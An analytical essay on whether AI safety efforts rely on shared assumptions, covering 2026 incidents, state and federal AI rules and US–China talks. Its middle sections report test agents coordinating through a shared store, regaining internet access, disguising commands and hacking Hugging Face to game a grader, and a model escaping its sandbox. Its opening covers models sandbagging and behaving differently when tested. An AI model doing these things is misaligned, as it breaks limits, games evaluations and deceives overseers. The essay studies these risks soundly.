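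Other experiments give mixed results on whether a model's thoughts about being tested affect its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes an experiment in which adding or removing such thoughts changed how often a model acted covertly, and another in which similar edits barely affected the answers of open-weight models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test, acting on it and controlling that response are separate abilities, which might explain the different results. Models can also recognise a test without writing anything about it, so counting written remarks gives only a lower bound on how often they do.

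According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator has already declined to give a verdict on one frontier model's alignment because the model often remarked that it was being tested, which made the results unreliable.

When a model behaves better in tests than in real use, several lines of work lose the same warning sign, because company safeguards and regulation both rely on evaluation results. Alignment researchers may conclude that a fix worked when the model has only learned to recognise tests. Capability tests have a similar weakness, because a model can deliberately underperform. A model may also behave worse in a test than in real use if it treats the test as having no real consequences.

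Interpretability can partly address this problem. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during tests as it did with real users. But this method requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators usually lack.

### What OpenAI noticed before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended each agent to work alone without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found that about 1,200 agents contacted one another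 and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents were trying to cheat. Many had impossible tasks, and they had already worked out how to produce the hidden codes without solving anything. But they believed that an automated grader would check how they had got the codes, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's grader did not check this, so they did not need the attack even to cheat.

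The first signs came two months earlier. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. It left the note in Artifactory, a software store that the agents shared. OpenAI then had three chances to recognise what was going on, according to its technical report:

- In late May, an internal team saw agents using the store to exchange messages and reaching the internet without permission.
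- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory as a message board and as a stepping stone through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory. Investigators found that somebody had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI closed the gaps it knew about and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.

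Within a day of the restart, agents had built a new message board and regained internet access. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

People noticed all three warnings, but they treated each as a local technical problem, and nobody put the three together. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or didn't see its significance, although the June responders had identified it. The three warnings therefore gave much less protection than three independent ones would have done. OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of the early signals should have led it to respond sooner.

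Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI to stop the ExploitGym tests, and by 20 July it had found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored. It made its role public on 21 July.

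The agents' motive took longer to establish. In July, OpenAI (2026) said its models had been trying to get the test solutions. The fuller explanation, involving the imaginary check by the grader, came out five weeks later. The motive matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that wanted to fool the grader.

OpenAI also says that its system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running on these tests. This may slightly overstate how well the system would have done, since OpenAI had improved its monitors with hindsight. But the claim is believable because the agents discussed their plans openly.

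Nobody outside OpenAI has checked how the company handled its early warnings, which is the most important part of this story. Three investigators from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at 7 to 13 July, but their remit did not cover OpenAI's own response. About 7% of the transcripts they examined contained commands that the agents had disguised as other commands. The disguises were small experiments meant to fool the grader, but they also made the record misleading for human investigators.

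### Anthropic, Meta and Google

The incident prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own test runs. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations, according to Ortutay's *A timeline of developments in AI safety* for the Associated Press. Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, and did so only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

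The last three of these four cases share a cause, so the four are not independent confirmations of the danger. The security company Irregular was running the tests for Meta and Google, and it said that Meta's case involved a fault in the test environment that Anthropic had already disclosed. Because several competing developers relied on the same contractor to contain their models, the same fault could let out models from several companies, and none of those companies seems to have noticed promptly.

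Governments learned of some incidents even later. In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an OpenAI agent had got into a Medicare statistics portal on 18 June, and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to disclose it. The portal held only aggregate data. OpenAI also found that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways. Transluce, an AI evaluator, reported failed hacking attempts on one US and one Canadian government site.

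### Earlier signs that drew little response

None of this should have been a complete surprise. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay in an AI policy newsletter, lists several earlier events that might have been warnings:

- In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used its Claude Code tool to automate 80% to 90% of the work in several successful operations. A congressional hearing followed, but it also covered quantum and cloud computing.
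- Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies, including the tax and elections authorities, and stole hundreds of millions of records. AI did about 75% of the work. In a related attack on a water utility, Claude picked out the systems that run the physical equipment as a target without being asked.
- In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview had escaped its sandbox and posted on public web pages without instruction. This was in a 244-page report on the model.
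- On 1 July the security company Sysdig described JadePuffer, apparently the first ransomware attacker to run on AI from start to finish.

People directed the Chinese and Mexican attacks, so these were warnings about misuse and only indirectly about losing control of a model. The Mythos escape is the closest precedent, and Anthropic noticed it, if only because the model emailed a researcher, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while, and that staff patched each escape route as they found it. This is a reasonable way to fix software faults, but it may have taught people to see escapes as routine.

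### What the warning had produced by December 2026

The companies acted first and did the most. OpenAI locked away the main model involved, paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations.

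These measures didn't prevent a repeat. On 20 September an agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company stopped the run, and within a week it had paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It responded much faster than in the spring, when agents kept internet access for weeks.

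Two days after news of that pause, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had made large gains in completing tasks but had also acted without authorisation. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, cited the company's high bar for safety and alignment. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so the delay to the product line was short.

OpenAI's threshold did less than it should have. The company had promised to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models…*, quotes several experts who thought the models behind the attack had plainly reached that level. One conceded that the wording is open to dispute, because a model has to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about this. It did impose a pause, but only by making a new decision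 after the harm, which a threshold is meant to avoid.

Officials reacted quickly, mostly by asking for information. On 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee called OpenAI's chief executive in for a briefing, and 15 Republican state attorneys general demanded that the company preserve its records. Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena later that month, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). This had not led to a federal law by the end of November.

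The best-known bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a system. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure and cited the attack, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the draft is dated 13 July, before the intrusion was public. The attack therefore publicised an existing idea. The bill covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", so it would probably not have covered this attack. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it was still in committee in late November.

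Existing state laws have a similar gap. Booth reports that the safety laws in California and New York require companies to disclose an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI therefore had no legal duty to disclose what happened at Hugging Face. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September to share information on AI dangers, but Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, also reports that Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

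### Preparing for a warning

Digital Spirits argues that whether a warning has any effect depends a lot on who presents it and how. The Hugging Face attack made a good story, and OpenAI, which had authority, stressed its importance. By contrast, Anthropic described the Mythos escape in a long technical document, and the details of the Mexican attacks came from less well-known security firms. On this view, people should build ways to identify important incidents and explain them clearly, rather than expect warnings to be noticed and understood on their own.

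This is plausible but hard to separate from other explanations. The Hugging Face attack had an outside victim that went public on its own, hundreds of agents working together, and no human attacker. The Mythos escape had far less of this. Digital Spirits also suggests that OpenAI drew more official attention than Anthropic partly because its model used a previously unknown flaw, which is a difference in the facts rather than their presentation. Presentation can only help with the later steps, and at OpenAI the warnings failed earlier, among staff who had direct access to the evidence and didn't need it presented well.

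Relying on presentation also has drawbacks. The companies with the most authority to announce an incident have commercial reasons to play it down or dramatise it, and safety researchers who expect disaster may be tempted to overstate ambiguous evidence. If several prominent warnings are not followed by serious harm, people may ignore the next one.

Another approach is to decide on the response before the warning comes, while nobody is panicking or has a product about to launch. When OpenAI's most severe alarms go off, responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, by contrast, the on-call staff needed a reason to stop the test. The new rule is probably the most useful change to come out of the incident, but it applies only to alarms with the most severe rating, which the June alert for scanning a network might not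 have received.

Aviation and health care are the usual models for tracing the causes of incidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes how formal reporting systems in such fields collect near misses as well as accidents, which helps investigators find root causes. A law that covers only incidents risking 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage would exclude nearly all near misses. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. These researchers would be allowed to run the models and analyse their training data. METR admits that while drafting its report on OpenAI, it worried that companies might stop inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of its judgement calls. A legal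 right of access for outside investigators would remove that pressure.

Governments could prepare in the same way by agreeing in advance what they would do after a particular kind of incident. The Kill Switch bill shows that a prepared text can be introduced quickly. It also shows the weakness of preparing, since its drafters had not expected the first famous incident to happen inside a test.

All these measures assume that there will be a warning to respond to. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, doubts this in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She calls the attack a major warning that may be the last clear one, because later agents could hide their actions better and companies could paper over problems. She thinks that within six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation going inside an AI company. This forecast is her personal judgement, but the agents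 had already put serious effort into altering their own records, and she believes they could easily have hidden more if they had been trying to fool people instead of a grader.

If she is right, alarms will matter less and deliberate searches more. Anthropic found its three break-ins only by reviewing old test runs, which it did because another company had been embarrassed. A developer could run such searches on a schedule, but it would still need records that its models could not have changed.

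## The assumption that governments will be able to act

A developer that searches its own records and finds something alarming might prefer to keep it quiet. Much safety work takes for granted that a government could find out anyway, and could then make the developer stop or pay for safeguards. A functioning state, in the sense that safety work needs, has six things:

- Information. It learns what developers have built and what has gone wrong.
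- Expertise. Its staff can judge that information without relying on the company that supplied it.
- Power to decide. Some official or legislature can order a developer to do something, or to stop.
- Enforcement. Disobeying costs a developer more than obeying.
- Continuity. Its rules outlast the politicians who made them.
- Credibility. Other states expect it to keep its agreements and can check whether it does.

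An international agreement needs all six capacities, while a domestic rule can work without credibility abroad. Strength in one capacity mostly can't make up for the lack of another. Excellent testers can't help a government stop a danger if it has no legal powers, and sweeping powers don't help if it never hears about the danger.

A government can fail to act because it doesn't want to or because it can't. The difference matters for plans that rely on a frightening event to change politicians' minds. Such an event can create the will to act within days, but trained testers, legal powers and a rival country's trust take months or years to build. A lack of will can also lead to a lack of capacity, since a government that sees no need for a testing agency will let it decline, and then be unable to act when it wants to.

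### Where the assumption is easy to miss

Regulation, audits and treaties depend on governments openly. An audit, for example, protects few people unless failing it has consequences.

The dependence is less visible in technical work. If a law made every developer bear the safety tax, none would fall behind its domestic competitors as a result. Inexpensive methods don't need this help, but researchers who work on an expensive one, such as Scientist AI, are betting that some government will require or fund it, even if they never mention politics.

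Evaluation results need to go to somebody with the authority to act on them. The British government set up the AI Security Institute as a research body, not a regulator, and it tests companies' models by agreement. When the institute reported on 1 December that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest network it simulates, OpenAI had already launched the model. The institute had the information and the expertise, and its report was useful to people who defend networks, but OpenAI decided whether to launch.

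### What governments had in place by December 2026

As of July 2026, most governments had balked at mandatory rules on how developers guard against losing control of their models, according to *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026). In the United States, the binding rules come from three states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, adds annual independent third-party audits for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

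Laws in just three states can have a large effect because developers sell the same models everywhere. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three states' laws as similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice. Lawmakers estimate that these states make up about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

The Illinois audits are weaker than they sound. They check whether a company followed its own published standards (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026), so a company with a vague framework should pass more easily than one with a strict framework. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and the penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).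 Even for the smallest company subject to audits, $3 million is about 0.6% of a year's revenue, and bad publicity would probably cost more.

At the federal level, President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2 June 2026), set up voluntary vetting of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The vetting concerns cyberattack, not misalignment, and one clause rules out using the order to create a mandatory licence.

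Officials finished the vetting framework by its August deadline and kept it secret. They also classified the benchmarks and thresholds, although OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that the framework would exempt cheaper models that anyone can download. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. There are good reasons not to publish a test for hacking ability, since attackers and developers could both learn from it, but those reasons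 don't obviously apply to the rules about who tests what and when. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a proposal to strengthen the order, objects to relying on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence.

Expertise is also thin. The Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

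At a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two governments' statements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word, a modest sign that they had agreed on something definite.

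When Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then announced that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. But Bessent referred at one point to "any military decisions" and at others only to "major" operations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An automated air-defence system might break the wider rule but comply with the narrower one. Udinmwen reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Nothing the two governments have announced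 limits what AI systems anyone may train or lets either side inspect the other.

### How long the rules take to arrive

The table compares the delay between each measure's adoption and its start with METR's November estimate that AI's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. That rate is probably a little too fast for late 2025, and the table leaves out the time spent drafting and negotiating each measure.

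| Measure | Adopted | Starts | Wait | Growth in AI's time horizon during the wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal vetting framework (voluntary) | June 2026 | August 2026 | 2 months | 1.5 times |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 3 months | 1.8 times |
| Illinois's SB 315, disclosure to the state and whistleblower duties | July 2026 | January 2027 | 6 months | 3 times |
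| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | 12 months | 10 times |
| Illinois's SB 315, audits | July 2026 | January 2028 | 18 months | 32 times |

The voluntary measure was the quickest, and the one that puts outside auditors inside companies is the slowest. The delay is partly justified, because auditors need time to learn the work and companies need time to prepare for them.

A long delay harms some rules more than others. A duty to report an incident within 72 hours is as useful for a powerful model as for a weak one, but a rule that names particular tests or dangers could be out of date before it takes effect. The state laws mostly avoid this by making companies write and publish their own frameworks, which they can update. However, this lets the companies decide what goes in them.

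Congress has moved more slowly than the states. In a letter to party leaders, Colorado senator John Hickenlooper complained that the Senate "is acting too slowly" and proposed a special committee on AI. He also asked the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 19 November 2026). Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026), and Senate Democrats are debating how to set guardrails quickly (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026). But Hickenlooper expects them to hold at most 56 of the 100 seats. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 if everyone votes. A strong law therefore needs either Trump's signature or a lot of Republican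 support. Issuing subpoenas is easier, so the new Congress will probably gather more information before it gives the government new powers.

### How a government could lose the ability to act

Governments could also lose some of the capacity they have.

Regulatory capture occurs when regulated companies steer their regulator. People in Washington make two opposite accusations of it. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", meaning that leading companies wanted complicated rules that only they could meet. Yet Sacks and other technology leaders reportedly called Trump before he put off signing a broader version of the executive order on 21 May (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The version he signed 12 days later gave the government 30 days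 with a model instead of the proposed 90 (the law firm Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*).

Neither accusation has been proved. A president may shorten a review because he believes in speed, and any sensible government consults the companies because they know most about their models. But while the framework stays secret, outsiders can't tell whether the companies are only advising the government or have captured the process.

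A change of president has already reversed US AI safety policy once. A 2023 order by President Biden required developers of the most advanced models to share safety test results with the government. The Trump administration revoked the order on its first day in office (Mondaq, 2026) and did not set up a voluntary system of its own for more than 16 months. The next president could revoke that system just as easily. The risk of reversal also weakens US credibility abroad, because a foreign government has little reason to make concessions for a promise that may last only until the next election.

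The three state laws are harder to repeal and look like backups for one another, but a single act of Congress could override them all. In June, members of the House proposed pre-empting state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A Senate draft in September would also override state laws, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That could be a good exchange if the government used those powers.

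War or another crisis would compete for officials' attention and change what they want from AI. The United States was in armed conflict with Iran in the summer of 2026 and still finished its vetting framework on time, so a limited war evidently leaves some capacity. A confrontation with China would be much more serious, because each government would see its own developers as part of its defence and be reluctant to slow them. Bessent already describes a lead for American labs as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes those curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington as tests of a fragile détente. If the truce ends, the incident channel will probably end too.

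A different danger is that a small group uses AI to take over the state itself, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers and officials, and any of them may refuse. AI systems that could do those jobs would remove this check. Davidson and colleagues worry about three things: AI workforces loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties built into widely used systems, and a few people having sole access to the most powerful AI abilities.

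No such coup has occurred, and armies and ministries still depend on people. But the argument complicates the case for strong government, because the central control over AI that would let a state enforce safety rules would also be valuable to anyone trying to capture it. Safeguards against reckless companies can therefore conflict with safeguards against coups. Protection against coups comes from having many people who could say no. The agreement between Trump and Xi would help little, because it only requires a human to be involved, and that human could be the one launching the coup.

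A government could also lose control without anyone seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and five co-authors, argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of that work, governments could give less weight to what people want, even if nobody intended this and every AI system did as its operator asked. Economic and cultural institutions might also become less responsive to people and reinforce the effect. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to influence politics.

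The usual comparison is with countries that live on oil revenue, many of which are less answerable to their citizens than countries that depend on taxing them. The comparison isn't exact, since Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions that are already sound can survive the change. People could also use the vote, while it still counts, to claim a share of the new wealth and a say in how it is used. This failure is hard to prevent because officials and courts would go on working normally throughout, so nobody might ever see a need to act. A state like this could meet all six requirements and still fail, because it would be using them to serve somebody other than its citizens.

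### Whether companies could do the job instead

If governments can't act, developers might still restrain themselves. Anthropic's record is the most informative test of this, because it had made the most explicit promise. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded what its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones carry on, the world could end up less safe.

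This reasoning is convenient for a company that wants to keep competing, but it describes the incentive correctly. The safety tax creates the same problem. A promise to pause if everyone else does might be easier to keep, but somebody would have to check that the others had stopped. Competition law may also restrict agreements between rivals to slow down, so even a deal among companies could need government approval.

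Companies do sometimes stop voluntarily, as OpenAI did when it paused work on its most capable models in September. But OpenAI alone decided when to stop and when to resume, and a pause like that lasts only as long as the company can afford it.

An intermediate option is an industry body that sets standards. According to Kahn and Forlini, the White House was in July reviewing a proposal for one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested something similar, with membership voluntary at first and mandatory once its safety assessments proved reliable. Such a body could supply expertise that governments lack, but it would still need the state. FINRA works only because the law makes brokers join and a federal agency supervises it.

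### Evidence that states can still act quickly

The best evidence comes from June 2026, when the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and on Fable, the public version with safeguards, in the same week as the executive order. Amazon had found a way round Fable's protections against misuse for hacking. Kahn and Forlini report that the controls forced Anthropic to disable both models for everyone, including its own staff. The government lifted them two weeks later, after Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards and agreed to help build a common scale for grading such bypasses. OpenAI said the government asked it at around the same time to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol, which reached the general public only on 9 July, after talks about its safeguards.

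An administration that had rejected mandatory licensing was able to take a leading model off the market and delay another, so the lack of a licensing system was mainly a matter of will. Other governments also acted after the summer's incidents. Capelouto (2026), in *Tech companies play whack-a-mole with rogue AI*, describes a general hardening of positions, including in South Korea, where hackers had used an AI system. California, New York and Illinois passed broadly similar laws within ten months. The United States and China, which had no channel for AI incidents, agreed on one about two months after the Hugging Face attack.

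There are three reasons not to rely too much on these examples. First, the government used export law, which wasn't designed for the purpose and proved a blunt tool. Second, it depended on Amazon to find the flaw and on Anthropic to comply, and a company that hid its problems or operated from another country might have been harder to deal with. Third, improvised decisions are hard to predict, so developers can't plan around them and foreign governments can't easily treat them as commitments. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August members of Congress criticised the administration's approach as "ad-hoc".

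The government also intervened at release, but the summer's worst incident happened during an OpenAI test that ran without the usual safeguards. Some of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but talks about safeguards for customers could not have stopped them. Peter Wallich, who used to work for the UK's institute, told Kahn and Forlini that most AI regulation is "fundamentally limited" because it doesn't cover what developers do with models inside their own companies. California's summaries of internal risk are a partial exception, but the companies write them themselves.

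## Do the assumptions fail together, and is the charge sound?

All three states with AI safety laws passed them before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so legislatures can act without a famous incident, although one may help them go further. The table contains the same kind of judgement for every line of work and each of the three assumptions. Someone else could reasonably move several entries by one step.

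| Line of work | Gradual progress | Recognisable warnings | Functioning state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluations | needs it | needs it | helped by it |
| Interpretability | helped by it | helped by it | does not need it |
| Alignment training | needs it | helped by it | does not need it, unless the method is expensive |
| Company frameworks | needs it | needs it | helped by it |
| National regulation | needs it | helped by it | needs it |
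| International agreements | needs it | needs it | needs it |

Five of the six lines depend on gradual progress, three on recognisable warnings, and only two on a functioning state. The worry about shared assumptions is therefore mostly that progress may not be gradual.

Even there, the lines of work require different conditions. Alignment training depends on smooth progress, regulation and international agreements depend on slow progress, and evaluations and company frameworks usually depend on both. Fast but smooth progress would hurt four of these five lines, and a sudden jump after several years of slow progress would hurt three.

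Interpretability depends least on the three assumptions. Its tools may carry over to a much more capable model if that model's network works in a similar way, but in 2025 Shah and colleagues did not consider interpretability mature enough to rely on.

### How the assumptions affect one another

A sudden jump in capability would probably make the other two assumptions false as well. If one training run took AI from harmless to dangerous, nobody would see a weak version of the danger first. Governments would also have little time to respond, since even the voluntary US vetting scheme took two months to set up.

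Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) makes a similar connection. If AI takes longer to go from automating AI research to far exceeding people (a slower "takeoff"), institutions have more notice of each problem and more time to use AI systems they control to work on it. Forethought expects this to help most with dangers that nearly everyone would want to prevent if they saw them coming, such as pandemics.

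Governments can also slow AI progress. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) ranks plans by how much political will they need. Plan A requires strong international cooperation and allows about ten years for safety work. In Plan B the US government secures one to three years, and in Plan C the leading company uses its lead of two to nine months. In Plan D a small team inside a company does what it can with little support. So if governments can't act, progress will probably be faster too.

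Warnings can fail without any jump. A ship's captain may get no warning of a mutiny, even if the crew's discontent grows only a little each week. Mutineers who act too early get caught, so they keep quiet until enough of the crew has turned against the captain.

For AI, the relevant abilities are taking control, deceiving people, and judging whether an attempt would succeed. Even if all three improved smoothly, a system that became good at deception and at judging its chances before it could take control would probably succeed on its first serious attempt. The usual reply is that such a system would lie about smaller things first, and people would discover some of those lies. OpenAI's agents left signs for two months before they attacked Hugging Face, which supports the reply, but they were trying to fool a grader, not the staff.

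Alignment researchers have also disagreed about whether AI systems will be so similar that either all of them behave well or all of them are misaligned and waiting to act. Those who expect this point out that companies build many products from a few base models, that each generation helps build the next, and that further training tends to preserve a model's existing goals. A misaligned model facing replacement would then have little reason to act early, because its successor would probably share its goals.

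Others reply that similar designs needn't produce similar goals, and that even identical copies may have selfish goals that conflict. People might also find a misaligned system in the laboratory, even if it closely resembles the others. The July attack gives some support to both sides, because hundreds of agents cooperated readily, but anyone who looked at the message board could easily see them doing it.

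This dispute is partly about what counts as a warning. Minor signs, such as deception in a laboratory test, are almost certain to appear but may make people only slightly more careful, while a failed attempt by an AI to take control would alarm nearly everyone but may never happen.

Gradual progress might make it harder for governments to act. Kulveit points out in *Continuity Assumptions* that people who expect a sudden takeoff usually picture it happening in a political world much like today's. If progress is gradual, domestic and international politics will get strange well before the most dangerous systems arrive, so today's intuitions about how governments behave may not apply. Forethought adds that a longer wait means more years exposed to engineered pandemics and great-power conflict. I still expect a strained government with several years to do better than a healthy one with several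 weeks.

Gradual progress also leaves people with a lot to do. One commenter on Kulveit's essay argued that defences against plagues, attacks on power grids and attempts to provoke nuclear war would each have to be ready before a rogue AI could exploit the weakness they address. The people building them would have to obey laws, cooperate across borders, and perhaps trust their own AI with the computers that run nuclear weapons, while a rogue AI would face none of these limits.

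Warnings and governments are the pair most likely to offset each other. The United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents about two months after the Hugging Face attack, and a government that responds to one warning can require companies to report the next. A commenter on the forum essay *What success looks like* doubted that such responses would achieve much, because after an accident other countries might just get angry at the country responsible and fix the specific weakness. New rules might also cover how companies release AI but not how they develop it. The AI Kill Switch bill fits this prediction, because it excludes the kind of test in which the attack began. The US–China channel is a counterexample, although no country blamed another for that attack.

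Fast progress and ineffective government seem most likely to occur together, since each makes the other worse. A jump would nearly always remove the warnings, but they might not come even without one. A clear warning can sometimes make up for a weak government, but only if the government still has time to respond.

Whether these connections help depends on the work. Suppose that each assumption has a 20% chance of being false. International agreements need all three to be true, which happens 51% of the time if the assumptions fail independently and 80% of the time if they always fail together. But the connections make it more likely that three efforts that each depend on a different assumption will all lose their basis at once. The chance that all three assumptions are false is 0.8% if they fail independently and 20% if they always fail together. A funder who spreads money across the three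 assumptions is therefore less protected than it seems.

### The charge

The charge of false diversification has four premises:

1. The field intends its lines of work as backups for one another.
2. Most of them need the same conditions.
3. Those conditions may well be false.
4. Little effort covers the case where they are.

If all four are true, the field is much less safe than its variety of projects suggests. The charge seems to me mostly right about gradual progress. It exaggerates the harm of sharing an assumption, because many of the lines of research aren't really backups for one another, but that isn't reassuring.

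### Are the lines of work backups?

Companies that adopt defence in depth describe their own protections as backups. Across the field, though, much of the work forms a chain. Evaluations find a danger, a framework or law sets out what must happen next, a government enforces it, and an international agreement extends it to other countries.

The forum essay *We need breadth first AI safety plans* treats Google DeepMind's 2025 plan as a chain too, arguing that it fails if any one of eight conditions fails. If the conditions were independent and each 90% likely to hold, the plan would have a 43% chance of working. The essay recommends plans with alternatives. One of the eight conditions already has alternatives, since it holds if either developers can align the AI that will help with later safety work or misalignment is easy to spot.

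By the earlier numbers, sharing an assumption does much less harm in chains than among backups. But the two chains that shared an assumption still both failed 39% of the time, while the four backups all failed 13% of the time. Having few separate ways to succeed is therefore a bigger problem for a field made of chains than false diversification.

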